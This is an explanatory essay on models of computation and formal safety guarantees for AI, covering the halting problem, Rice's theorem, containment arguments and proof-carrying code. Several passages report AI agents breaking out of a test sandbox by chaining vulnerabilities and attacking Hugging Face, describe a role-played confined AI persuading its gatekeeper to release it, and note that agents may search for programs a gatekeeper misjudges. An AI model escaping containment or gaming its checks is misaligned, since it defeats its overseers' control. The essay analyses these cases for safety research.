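# Idealised models of computation and formal guarantees about AI systems

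## Turing machines, the Church-Turing thesis and what a formal guarantee consists of

A formal guarantee about an AI system is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a stated requirement, together with the claim that the real system behaves as the model does. Engineers have produced such guarantees for parts of aircraft control and some medical-device software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the practice to AI systems in general, including those whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

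Such a proof must be about a mathematical object. The simplest general model of a computer is the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Unlike any real computer, it has unlimited memory, never breaks down and is never interrupted. Logicians, software verifiers and AI safety researchers disagree about how much a proof built on such a model establishes about a trained network running on real chips.

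### The Turing machine

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that stands over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (one square left or right) and the state to enter. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, writes the machine as a quadruple (Q, Σ, s, δ), where Q is the set of states, Σ the set of symbols, s the starting state and δ the rule table, a function from Q × Σ to Σ × {L, R} × Q.

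One of De Mol's examples has two states and two symbols, and starts on a tape with 0 in every square. In state q1 it writes 0, moves right and enters q2. In state q2 it writes 1, moves right and enters q1. The first four steps go like this:

| Steps taken | Written so far | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | q1 |
| 1 | 0 | q2 |
| 2 | 0 1 | q1 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 | q2 |
| 4 | 0 1 0 1 | q1 |

Some Turing machines are meant to run for ever, because Turing designed his machines to print the digits of real numbers, most of which have no last digit. Others stop, such as De Mol's adding machine, which has four working states and a halting state. It takes two numbers written as blocks of 1s with a gap between them, where a block of n + 1 ones stands for the number n. The machine erases the first 1, fills the gap with a 1, then goes back and erases one more. To add 3 and 4, it starts with blocks of four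 and five 1s and ends with a single block of eight, which stands for 7.

Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which reads the rule table of any other machine from its own tape and simulates that machine. This is the idea of a stored program, and it is why the Turing machine became the standard model of a general-purpose computer.

### The Church-Turing thesis

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing wanted to model that person's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, needing no insight, to get the result in finitely many steps. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function computable by an effective method. The converse is easy to show,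 since a person with a pencil can work through any machine's rule table. The American logician Alonzo Church had arrived at an equivalent claim a few months earlier using his lambda calculus, a system for computing by repeated substitution.

Nobody has proved the thesis, and Turing thought that nobody could. The difficulty is in justifying the premises that a proof would need. Turing listed what he took to be the essential features of a clerk's calculation, such as that the clerk takes in a bounded number of squares at a glance, alters one symbol at a time and has finitely many relevant states of mind. It follows as a theorem that a Turing machine can do the clerk's work. To prove the thesis, someone would also have to prove that these premises cover every possible step-by-step method. The usual explanation, which goes back to the logician Stephen Kleene, is that the thesis can't be proved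 because it joins a vague notion to a precise one. But the converse of the thesis does too, and, as Elliott Mendelson pointed out, everyone accepts its short proof. Saul Kripke has argued that the thesis can be proved by treating computation as a kind of logical deduction. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, reply that his argument depends on the claim that first-order logic can express every mathematical argument, and that this claim can't itself be proved.

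Turing's analysis of the clerk is probably the strongest support for the thesis. Textbooks usually prefer two other arguments. No one has found a counterexample in ninety years, and every serious attempt to define computability (Church's, Turing's, Emil Post's, and later ones based on registers or string rewriting) has produced exactly the same class of functions. Georg Kreisel objected that this agreement does not rule out an error shared by all the definitions. There is also a precedent for caution. In the 1920s Wilhelm Ackermann described a computable function that is not primitive recursive, although one might have hoped until then that the primitive recursive functions were all the computable ones. Still, logicians overwhelmingly accept the thesis, and no part of the debate over AI guarantees depends on doubting it.

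The Church-Turing thesis is about methods, though people often take it to be about machines. Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, seems to have been the first to separate the two explicitly, in 1980. The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that no physical system can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. In 1985 Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a broader thesis, whose current form is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Gandy argued that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any discrete, deterministic device if there is a lower limit on the size of its parts and an upper limit on the speed of its signals. Some exotic hypothetical designs would compute more than a Turing machine can. In one, proposed by István Németi, an observer flies into a rotating black hole while a computer left on Earth runs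 for ever, and the observer learns in a finite time by his own clock whether the computation ever stopped. Copeland and Shagrir find no evidence that the physical theses are false in the actual universe, but still think it premature to assert them.

*Church-Turing thesis*, by Sevilla Molina and Rogstad on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, is one example of the confusion between the original thesis and the physical one. It states the original thesis but then explains "effectively computable" as computable "by physical means", which turns a claim about what a human clerk can compute into a claim about physics. The practical worry is that the physical thesis seems to offer a verifier more assurance than it does. If Deutsch and Wolfram are right, some Turing machine can simulate a given chip to any desired accuracy, including its heat and stray voltages. But the machine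 in a typical proof about software reproduces only the program, and the physical thesis gives no reason to think that only the program matters.

A third claim, the extended Church-Turing thesis, concerns efficiency. In Andrew Yao's version, if a device computes a function in time T(n) on inputs of length n, a Turing machine can compute it in time T(n)^k, for some fixed k. This is an empirical hypothesis, and Peter Shor's fast method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer may refute it. Even if it is true, the bound is loose, since with k = 2 a computation that takes the device a million steps could take the Turing machine a million million.

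### What equivalence preserves

Logicians call two models of computation equivalent when they compute the same functions, where a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines*, a set of course notes, lists variants of the Turing machine with several tapes, a two-dimensional tape, or a head that reads many symbols at once. None of these variants can compute a function that the standard machine cannot.

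Machines that are equivalent, in that they compute the same function, can still get from input to output in different ways. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, every cell updates at the same moment. A Turing machine can work out each successive pattern, but Copeland and Shagrir note that it can only simulate that process, not duplicate it, because it changes one square at a time. Equivalent machines can also differ in how long a computation takes, how much energy it uses, what happens if a part fails halfway, and whether the program can respond to something that arrives while it is running. For example, two programs that check a password can compute the same function even if one compares every character before it answers and the other stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who times the second program's responses can use them to guess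 the password one character at a time.

The deliberate simplifications in the Turing machine, its idealisations, come to five:

- Memory is unlimited. De Mol points out that some Turing-computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.
- Steps have no duration. One can count them, but a step is neither a nanosecond nor a year, and any finite number of them is acceptable.
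- All the input is on the tape at the start. Turing did describe a "choice machine", whose next state can depend on an outside operator, and contrasted it with the automatic kind that now bears his name.
- Nothing goes wrong. An undated course page from Earlham College asks students to imagine a machine that never breaks down, even if its program takes longer than a cycle between big bangs.
- Running the machine has no physical side effects. It gives off no heat and no radio signal, and it does not disturb the memory of the machine next to it.

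The first two are there because, as De Mol explains, Turing did not want a function to count as uncomputable merely for lack of paper or time. They make negative results very strong. If no machine with an endless tape can compute a function, then no laptop can either, so long as a laptop is a finite version of a Turing machine. But the same assumptions make positive results, including guarantees, harder to apply to a particular computer. A program that provably gives the right answer on an endless tape can run out of memory on a laptop, and the proof does not cover what it does then.

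### The parts of a guarantee

The mathematical part of a formal guarantee has three components: a model M of the system, a specification, and a proof that M meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues include in the model a "world model", a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. They include it because harm depends on the effects of the system's outputs, and without a world model a verifier can prove things only about the outputs themselves. Their verifier may produce a proof or, failing that, a bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

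Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supply a convenient language for all this. A run of a program is an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats for ever). A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. Write B(M) for the runs of the model, B(D) for the runs of the deployed system as described in the model's vocabulary, and P for the specification. The proof establishes that B(M) ⊆ P. To conclude anything about the deployed system one also needs

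B(D) ⊆ B(M),

which is the adequacy claim: the deployed system does nothing that its model cannot do. From the two inclusions it follows at once that B(D) ⊆ P. The inclusion of M in P is a theorem. The inclusion of D in M is a statement about the world, and the support for it has to come from testing, inspection and engineering.

Many of the specifications that people want are safety properties in a technical sense. Informally, a safety property is a requirement that some bad event never happens. Alpern and Schneider's definition is that P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P. Two programs never using the same resource at once is an example. So a log file can refute a safety property, though no log file can confirm one. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates the point in the same form. The contrast is with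 liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as a program's finishing. No finite log refutes those, since the good thing may still be on its way. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more loosely, for whatever matters most in a system's behaviour.)

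The two-state machine from the table above is small enough for us to prove a complete guarantee about it. Suppose the specification is that the tape never holds two 1s side by side. The standard way to prove a safety property like this is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. One invariant that works here is that no two neighbouring squares hold 1, the square under the head and every square to its right hold 0, and in state q2 the square just to the left of the head also holds 0. This is true of the starting tape. A step from q1 writes a 0 and leaves it just to the left of the head. A step from q2 writes a 1 between two 0s. Both steps preserve the invariant, so the specification holds however long the machine runs.

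Suppose someone builds the machine from a pen, a roll of paper and a one-bit memory for the state. If the bit once fails to flip after the machine writes a 1, the machine stays in q2 and writes another 1 next to the last. The theorem still holds, because it is about M, and M has no rule that allows this. The adequacy claim, however, has failed. The same kind of failure has occurred on a larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

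One way to make the adequacy claim safer is to let the model M allow more behaviour than the system can produce. The claim requires only that M include everything the system does, so M can also include behaviour that never occurs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. The model gives a set of things that a person might do, rather than a single prediction, and the verifier has to check the specification against each. However, a model that allows too much will include disasters that cannot happen, and the proof will then fail even for a safe system.

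Verifiers involve the same trade-off. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every system that has it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. For unrestricted programs and most properties of interest, whether a program has the property is undecidable, so no verifier that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete. Those who want guarantees therefore keep soundness and accept that some good systems will be rejected. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and sound bounds on the probability of failure at level 9, and they consider only levels 8 and above strong enough. Soundness is also relative to the model, so a sound verifier working on an inadequate model can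 approve systems that later fail.

A model that is only nearly adequate can still support a guarantee, but the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the run lasts a million steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. Real errors may well be harmless, but a system that acts many times a second gets through a million steps quickly.

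When the model is itself learned, ε has to be measured. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on learned models with a measurable abstraction error, and takes this as a sign that learning and verification can work together. This is more a research programme than a result. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, is more cautious. It argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or execution can contribute to unsafe decisions. One of its aims is to identify which measurements would connect a model's behaviour to safety in operation.

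### Minimal models and the layers of a learned system

A model is not flawed merely because it leaves things out. Philosophers of science call a model minimal when it deliberately keeps only the features that make a difference to what it is meant to explain. Michael Weisberg's account of minimalist idealisation is close to this. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of arrows that point up or down and influence their neighbours. It includes almost none of the chemistry of iron, yet it accounts for how magnetisation vanishes near a critical temperature. Robert Batterman holds that such a model explains only once someone has also shown why the missing details do not matter, and physicists have mathematical techniques for showing this for magnets.

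The Turing machine began as a minimal model of a clerk. Turing's clerk has a finite memory for rules and a limited field of view, and does not eat or sleep, because eating and sleeping make no difference to which numbers the clerk can compute. Batterman asks for a demonstration that the omitted details are irrelevant, and the equivalence results roughly provide one. They show that the number of tapes and the shape of the paper make no difference to which functions the machine can compute, though the number of tapes matters a good deal for response time. The relevant question about a formal guarantee is therefore which properties of a learned system the omitted details don't affect, which is narrower than whether the model is realistic.

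The answer is likely to vary from one part of the system to another. A learned system is a trained network together with the code, hardware, settings and tools used to run it. Training fixes the network's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Code combines these weights with an input through a long series of multiplications and additions. On paper this gives an exact function, and a proof about that function can ignore the hardware. In practice, the arithmetic depends on the number format, software libraries and chips used, and results are rounded, so the function computed may differ slightly from the one on paper. A language model's settings include how much randomness goes into choosing each word and what standing instructions precede the user's text. In an agent, another program calls the network repeatedly, stores notes between calls, and passes the network's outputs to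 tools such as a web browser or a command line.

The idealisations look least realistic at that outermost layer, because input keeps arriving during the run, some of it from strangers, and tools are meant to have side effects. Yet a specification may be easiest to write there. Dalrymple and colleagues, following the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia, give the example of a self-driving car. Nobody knows how to define formally what it means for the car's vision network to classify objects correctly. A rule that the car as a whole must not hit anything is much easier to state, but proving that the car obeys it requires a model of the brakes, the road and the other drivers.

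## The view that computability theory rules out a general guarantee

Turing described his machines to prove that some problems have no mechanical solution, and several authors argue that checking AI systems for safety is one of those problems. On this view, no verifier, however fast, can always tell correctly whether an arbitrary program is safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the conclusion most broadly in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI system "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The core of the argument is a one-paragraph proof about Turing machines.

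### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from a description of a Turing machine and its input, whether the machine will ever stop. Every machine has a finite rule table, so one can list all the machines and number them. If some program D solved the problem, then for any numbers e and w it would stop and correctly output whether machine e halts on input w. One could then build a machine G that takes a number n and runs D to determine whether machine n halts on input n. If D outputs yes, G loops forever. If D outputs no, G halts. But G is a Turing machine too, so it has a number, g. When G runs on input g, it loops if D outputs that it halts, and halts if D outputs that it loops. D is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists. Pérez-Acle (2026) uses this version in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. Turing's original problem was whether a machine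 will ever print a given symbol, which is equivalent.

One can confirm that a machine halts by running it and waiting, but no procedure can confirm of every machine that runs for ever that it does so. Suppose some procedure eventually output "yes" for every machine that never halts, and for no others. One could then run this procedure alongside the machine itself, alternating steps, until one of the two finished. This would solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable. Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every member and for nothing else, so the set of halting machines is confirmable but the set of non-halting machines is not.

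### From halting to safety

The argument applies to any act that a program must never perform, such as deleting a hospital's records. For any machine e and input w, one can mechanically write a program that first simulates e on w, with no effect on anything outside itself, and then deletes the records if the simulation ever finishes. This program is safe exactly when e never halts on w. A verifier that correctly sorted every program into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A weaker verifier that eventually approved every safe program and never approved an unsafe one would confirm every case of non-halting, which is also impossible.

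Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, state two conditions the argument needs. At least one program must violate the specification, and running a simulation first must neither cause a violation nor prevent a later one. Most specifications people care about probably meet both conditions.

Pérez-Acle gives a less contrived example of such a program, one that a student could write. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that is not such a sum. It is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle tested the program with limits of between ten and a million steps, and it passed every time. The longest test covered every even number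 up to 2,000,004. He also tested a control program that performs the forbidden act when it finds a square of at least one million. The test caught this violation at step 1,001, so testing can catch violations that occur within the step limit.

In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result from halting to almost everything one might ask about what a program computes. Call a property of computed functions non-trivial if some programs compute a function that has it and others do not. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial property of this kind is undecidable. The proof reuses the same trick. Suppose that a program which never produces any output lacks the property, and pick a program q that has it. Build a program that, on any input, first simulates machine e on w and then behaves like q. If the simulation halts, the new program computes the same function as q and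 has the property. If not, it computes nothing and lacks it. Deciding the property would therefore decide halting. (If the silent program has the property, pick a q that lacks it.)

Rice's theorem covers only input-output behaviour. It does not apply to the question of whether a machine has at most 100 states, for example, which is non-trivial but can be answered by counting. Nor does it cover how long a program takes or what it writes in memory, since programs that compute the same function can differ in both. Gumbau Mezquita thinks that this restriction matters little, since safety is about what a system does and not about its source code. Kang and Kim are more careful, pointing out that escaping from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) is a property of a program's run and not of the function it computes. They therefore argue directly from the halting problem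 instead of using Rice's theorem.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), is the best-known application to AI. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They define a function Harm(R, D), which is true if running program R on input D harms humans, where D can be as complicated as the state of the world. Another function, Control(R, D), lets R run on D if and only if Harm(R, D) is false. They then define a program HaltHarm(T, I), which runs Turing machine T on input I and then runs a routine for harming people. A procedure that computed Harm for every program would solve the halting problem, by the reduction above. To apply this result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language has at least one harmful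 operation. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

With these assumptions the result can apply to a single machine. If a machine will carry out any program it receives as input, no procedure can sort its inputs perfectly into harmful and harmless. An AI agent with access to a command line roughly approximates such a machine. But the machine is easy to prove unsafe, since one possible input tells it to do harm straight away, and nobody would want to certify it. Someone might still prove that a different machine, which rejects such inputs, is harmless on every input.

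The title of the paper also claims more than the theorem supports. Control has to let every harmless program run. Without that requirement containment is trivially possible, since one can refuse to run anything, and the interesting cases lie in between. Pérez-Acle makes this precise. Let P be the set of programs that a gatekeeper may admit, and O the set that it is obliged to admit. It then needs a checkable set A such that

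O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

If O is the whole of P, no such set exists for safety, but if O is smaller there may well be one. For example, a gatekeeper that need only admit two-instruction programs that load a number and return it can recognise them by inspecting the instructions. Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case there will be a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a verifier that must always answer, but all its errors can be refusals of harmless programs, as is usual for sound verifiers.

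They anticipate this reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, and that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering, which the theorem does not support. Their comparison with busy beavers can support either side. A busy beaver is the Turing machine with a given number of states that writes the most symbols before it halts. In 2021 mathematicians knew the busy beavers only up to four states, and there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had managed to analyse. The difficulty of understanding such small machines might suggest that understanding a superintelligence is hopeless. The general problem remains undecidable, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled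 the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

Fox (2024) raises a different objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Besides the halting argument, Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem to argue that "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" are undecidable. Fox calls a trait semantic if machines that compute the same function always share it, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits, and he argues that being contained is syntactic. If a contained machine is changed so that it writes a secret on its tape and erases it before starting work, it still computes the same function, but anyone able to watch its memory learns the secret. He thinks that intelligence and morality are syntactic too, because speed matters to both. A chatbot that needs a year for each reply computes the same function as a fast one, but we would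 hesitate to call it intelligent.

Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but this has few consequences for containment. He accepts that containment is undecidable on the definition Alfonseca and colleagues use, which covers only outputs, and he suspects that it is also undecidable on his own definition. To support this suspicion, he cites role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded his human gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. These experiments are evidence that people can be persuaded, but they have little to do with decidability. The halting reduction gives a better reason. A program that simulates machine e and then writes the secret into memory leaks exactly when machine e halts, provided that the simulation itself doesn't write anything secret there.

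### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Kang and Kim restate the argument in terms of two recent events. In July 2026 agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. According to Kang and Kim, both events involved the same kind of loop, in which a statistical model proposes candidates (exploits in one case, proofs in the other) and a mechanical check accepts or rejects each one.

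The difference is in the logical form of what people wanted. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has violated the specification. One can always check this by running P for s steps. P is unsafe if

∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s),

and safe if

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s).

Logicians call the first kind of statement Σ₁ and the second Π₁. A single exploit, consisting of an input and a number of steps, is a finite witness that proves the Σ₁ statement. No list of passed tests or log file can prove the Π₁ statement. A mathematician looking for a proof of a theorem needs only one success, because the claim that a proof exists is Σ₁, but someone defending a sandbox needs the Π₁ statement that no exploit exists to be true.

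Kang and Kim prove that however good an AI attacker is, its failure to find an exploit does not guarantee that none exists. Their loop takes an instance of a problem, tries the candidates that the proposer suggests up to some limit, and answers "yes" at the first success or "no" if every candidate fails. Its "yes" is always correct. But if the problem is undecidable, as it is for unsafe programs, its "no" is wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, one could list those cases in a table and check the table before running the loop, which would decide the undecidable problem. The argument requires only that the proposer is a computable function that always returns a candidate, so it applies equally to a program that tries candidates in numerical order and to a network trained on every exploit ever recorded.

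A better proposer finds more exploits within a given budget, which is very useful, and a strong attacker's failure is surely better evidence of safety than a weak one's. Kang and Kim leave this aside because they define assurance as having a proof, so it does not come in degrees. Anyone willing to settle for a low probability of failure can accept their theorem and still care a great deal about how good the attacker was.

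Pérez-Acle compares a prohibition with two other kinds of requirement. A confidentiality rule requires that what a program publishes not depend on a secret bit, and a responsiveness rule requires that every input eventually get an answer. In his set-up, a gatekeeper reads a program before it runs and must back each verdict with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

| Requirement | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
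|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every input | No | No |

The last two rows come from variations on the halting construction. For responsiveness, one program ignores its input, simulates machine e, and answers when the simulation halts. It leaves its users waiting if and only if machine e never halts, so no procedure can confirm all such failures. A second program, on input n, simulates machine e for n steps, then loops for ever if e has halted and answers otherwise. It answers every input if and only if machine e never halts, so no procedure can confirm all the successes either.

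For confidentiality, Pérez-Acle assumes an observer who sees what a program publishes and in what order, but not when. A program that publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but only after the simulation halts if the secret is 1, leaks exactly when machine e never halts. A program that publishes the secret once the simulation halts leaks exactly when e halts, which gives the other half of the result. Many leaks are still easy to confirm, by running the program with each secret and finding different values in the same position. The difficulty arises when one run stops publishing and nobody can tell whether it has finished or is just slow.

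He also proves a general rule for requirements about visible behaviour. One can confirm that programs belong to a category exactly when every program in it produces a finite record of events that is enough to place it there, whatever it does afterwards, and a machine can list these records. He advises people who write requirements to ask for something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. This advice is good but limited, because a program can publish the attestation and then delete the hospital's records, and people who want a safety guarantee usually want to know that the program will never do such a thing.

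### Does complexity set a limit?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, derives a limit of another kind. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, while a typical random string has about as much complexity as it has digits. Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI system (the input, the output and the policy) as a string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. His theorem is that a sound formal theory T, whose proofs a machine can list, proves no statement of the form

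P(x) and K(x) > n

once n is large enough.

Gregory Chaitin published this proof in 1974. Suppose T proved a statement of the form K(x) > n for some very large n. A program could search through the proofs of T until it found one of such a statement, and then print x. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus roughly log n digits to write down n, which for large n is far shorter than n. So K(x) would be less than n. But T is sound, so K(x) is greater than n, which is a contradiction.

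Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity does not follow, because T may be able to prove P(x) even though it cannot prove K(x) > n. For example, if the policy is that a car's commanded speed must not exceed the limit given in the input, a verifier can certify every compliant interaction by comparing two numbers, however random the rest of the sensor data is. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. That would save the verifier the work of finding one, but it would not enlarge the set of outputs that T can certify, because on his definition T already certifies every output whose compliance it can prove.

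Pérez-Acle has a sounder result about size. For any sound verifier whose code is n bits long, there is a safe program of about n bits that the verifier never certifies. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. (A theorem of Kleene's guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.) If such a certificate existed, the verifier would have certified an unsafe program, which a sound verifier never does. So there is no such certificate, and the program searches forever without doing harm. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple verifiers with between 64 and 409 characters of code. A wrapper made each program 938 to 949 characters longer than its verifier. No verifier certified its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden act in 100,000 steps.

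We have just proved that these programs are safe, assuming the verifiers are sound. A stronger verifier could include that assumption and certify them, but there would then be another, slightly longer program that it could not certify.

### What the theorems leave open

All these results are about procedures that have to work for every program. As Kang and Kim say explicitly, the results do not imply that any particular program lacks a proof of safety. A program can be proved safe even though safety is undecidable in general, just as mathematicians can prove theorems even though provability is undecidable. Such a proof usually rests on an invariant, as the one about the two-state machine did. The proof is a finite object that a machine can check, so an AI system that is good at finding mathematical proofs could look for proofs of safety too. Real computers also have finite memory, so the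 halting theorem does not strictly apply to them, although this may help less than it seems to.

The pessimist still has an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal theory with mechanically listable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true Π₁ statements unproved, so some safe programs have no safety proof in that theory. Gumbau Mezquita relies on this, and the Goldbach program might be an example. Programmers can avoid writing code whose safety depends on an open problem in number theory. This is harder with a learned system, because training picks the weights and nobody knows beforehand whether the result will have a safety proof of manageable length. This seems to me the serious worry for AI, but it is about how difficult safety is to prove, which computability theory mostly doesn't address.

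Gumbau Mezquita also extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code. He models self-modification as a computable operation that turns one program into the next, and proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system certified safe today, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He argues that adding a second AI as supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. He grants that a single fixed, finite system can have a valid certificate at one moment, but concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting one.

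This view seems too strong. Suppose a system may adopt a change only when it comes with a proof that the new version meets the specification. The system can keep changing, and every version it adopts has a guarantee, but it must reject some harmless improvements because they lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code, in which each program arrives with a proof for the recipient to check, and counts it among the sacrifices that his theorems make unavoidable. The theorems show that there is a sacrifice, but not whether it is large.

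### How often the obstruction arises

Pérez-Acle tried to measure how often ordinary programs cause trouble. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple register machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing unsafe had happened. With a limit of eight steps, this test caught all the unsafe four-instruction programs but missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction ones. With 32 steps, it missed 0.2 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. With 64 steps it missed two programs in the whole sample, and with 128 or more it missed none. In a separate run through all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, sound methods that give no verdict in uncertain cases settled the safety of 98.2 per cent and made no mistakes.

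From 64 steps upwards, the confidentiality test wrongly failed between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on their length, and running it for longer made no difference. At the two longest limits he examined in detail, every wrongly failed program published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so one sequence was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

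Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". He warns that random strings of instructions are not a sample of what deployed agents write. Code that an AI assistant writes for an ordinary task has a purpose and a structure, which may make it easier to analyse than random code. But an agent trying to get something past a gatekeeper is searching for programs that the gatekeeper misjudges.

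The Hugging Face attack was adversarial, but it did not involve anything undecidable. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped by chaining together several previously unknown vulnerabilities. These were ordinary bugs, and the agents found them in a finite search. Kang and Kim note that nobody had written "no escape" as a formal specification with a proof attached, so a verifier had nothing to check.

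## The view that systems built to be verified can be guaranteed

The theorems about halting rule out a verifier that correctly judges every program. Engineers rarely need one, because they can choose which programs to build and refuse to run the rest. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose controlling advanced AI this way, with powerful hardware running only software that comes with a proof of its safety. Neither they nor Dalrymple and colleagues mention the halting problem, but both papers avoid it in the same way. In effect, Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has to admit only programs that carry a valid proof.

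### Running only what carries a proof

Proof-carrying code comes with a proof that the recipient checks before running it. The idea goes back to a 1998 thesis by the computer scientist George Necula. Early applications covered modest properties such as type safety, which means roughly that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to much stronger properties and add hardware that physically cannot run code without a valid proof. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it by drone. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any of these points.

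The plan relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be very hard. Checking takes time proportional to the length of the proof, and a complete checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, needs only about 300 lines of Python. People can leave the search to an AI they do not trust because the checker will reject a false proof whatever the AI's motives. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, and they would keep humans in control of the specification. Some useful specifications are easy to write. One of their examples is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, though this would not stop an attacker who has stolen a password.

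They expect that the software carrying these proofs will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of a language model look too messy to verify. They think networks are special for how they learn rather than how they run, so once a network has learned to do something, another AI could study it, extract the algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. This is probably the weakest step in the plan. It is plausible for a network that has learned to sort a list, a test case they suggest, but a language model's ability to summarise a contract may have no compact equivalent in ordinary code.

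Their subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence). They argue for this from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Even the largest computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. The inference is correct for a finite machine, because one could in principle prove any true safety property by listing every state the machine can reach. But the list may be far too long to write down. A system with no proof of usable length can still be safe, so the theorem doesn't show that unproved systems are dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about evidence is better. They accept that a system might be safe without an explicit proof, but point out that people would then have to rely on tests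 and impressions, which a clever adversary can manipulate.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a broader scheme called "guaranteed safe AI". Developers can build the AI system by any method, so a neural network can qualify. The system must come with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

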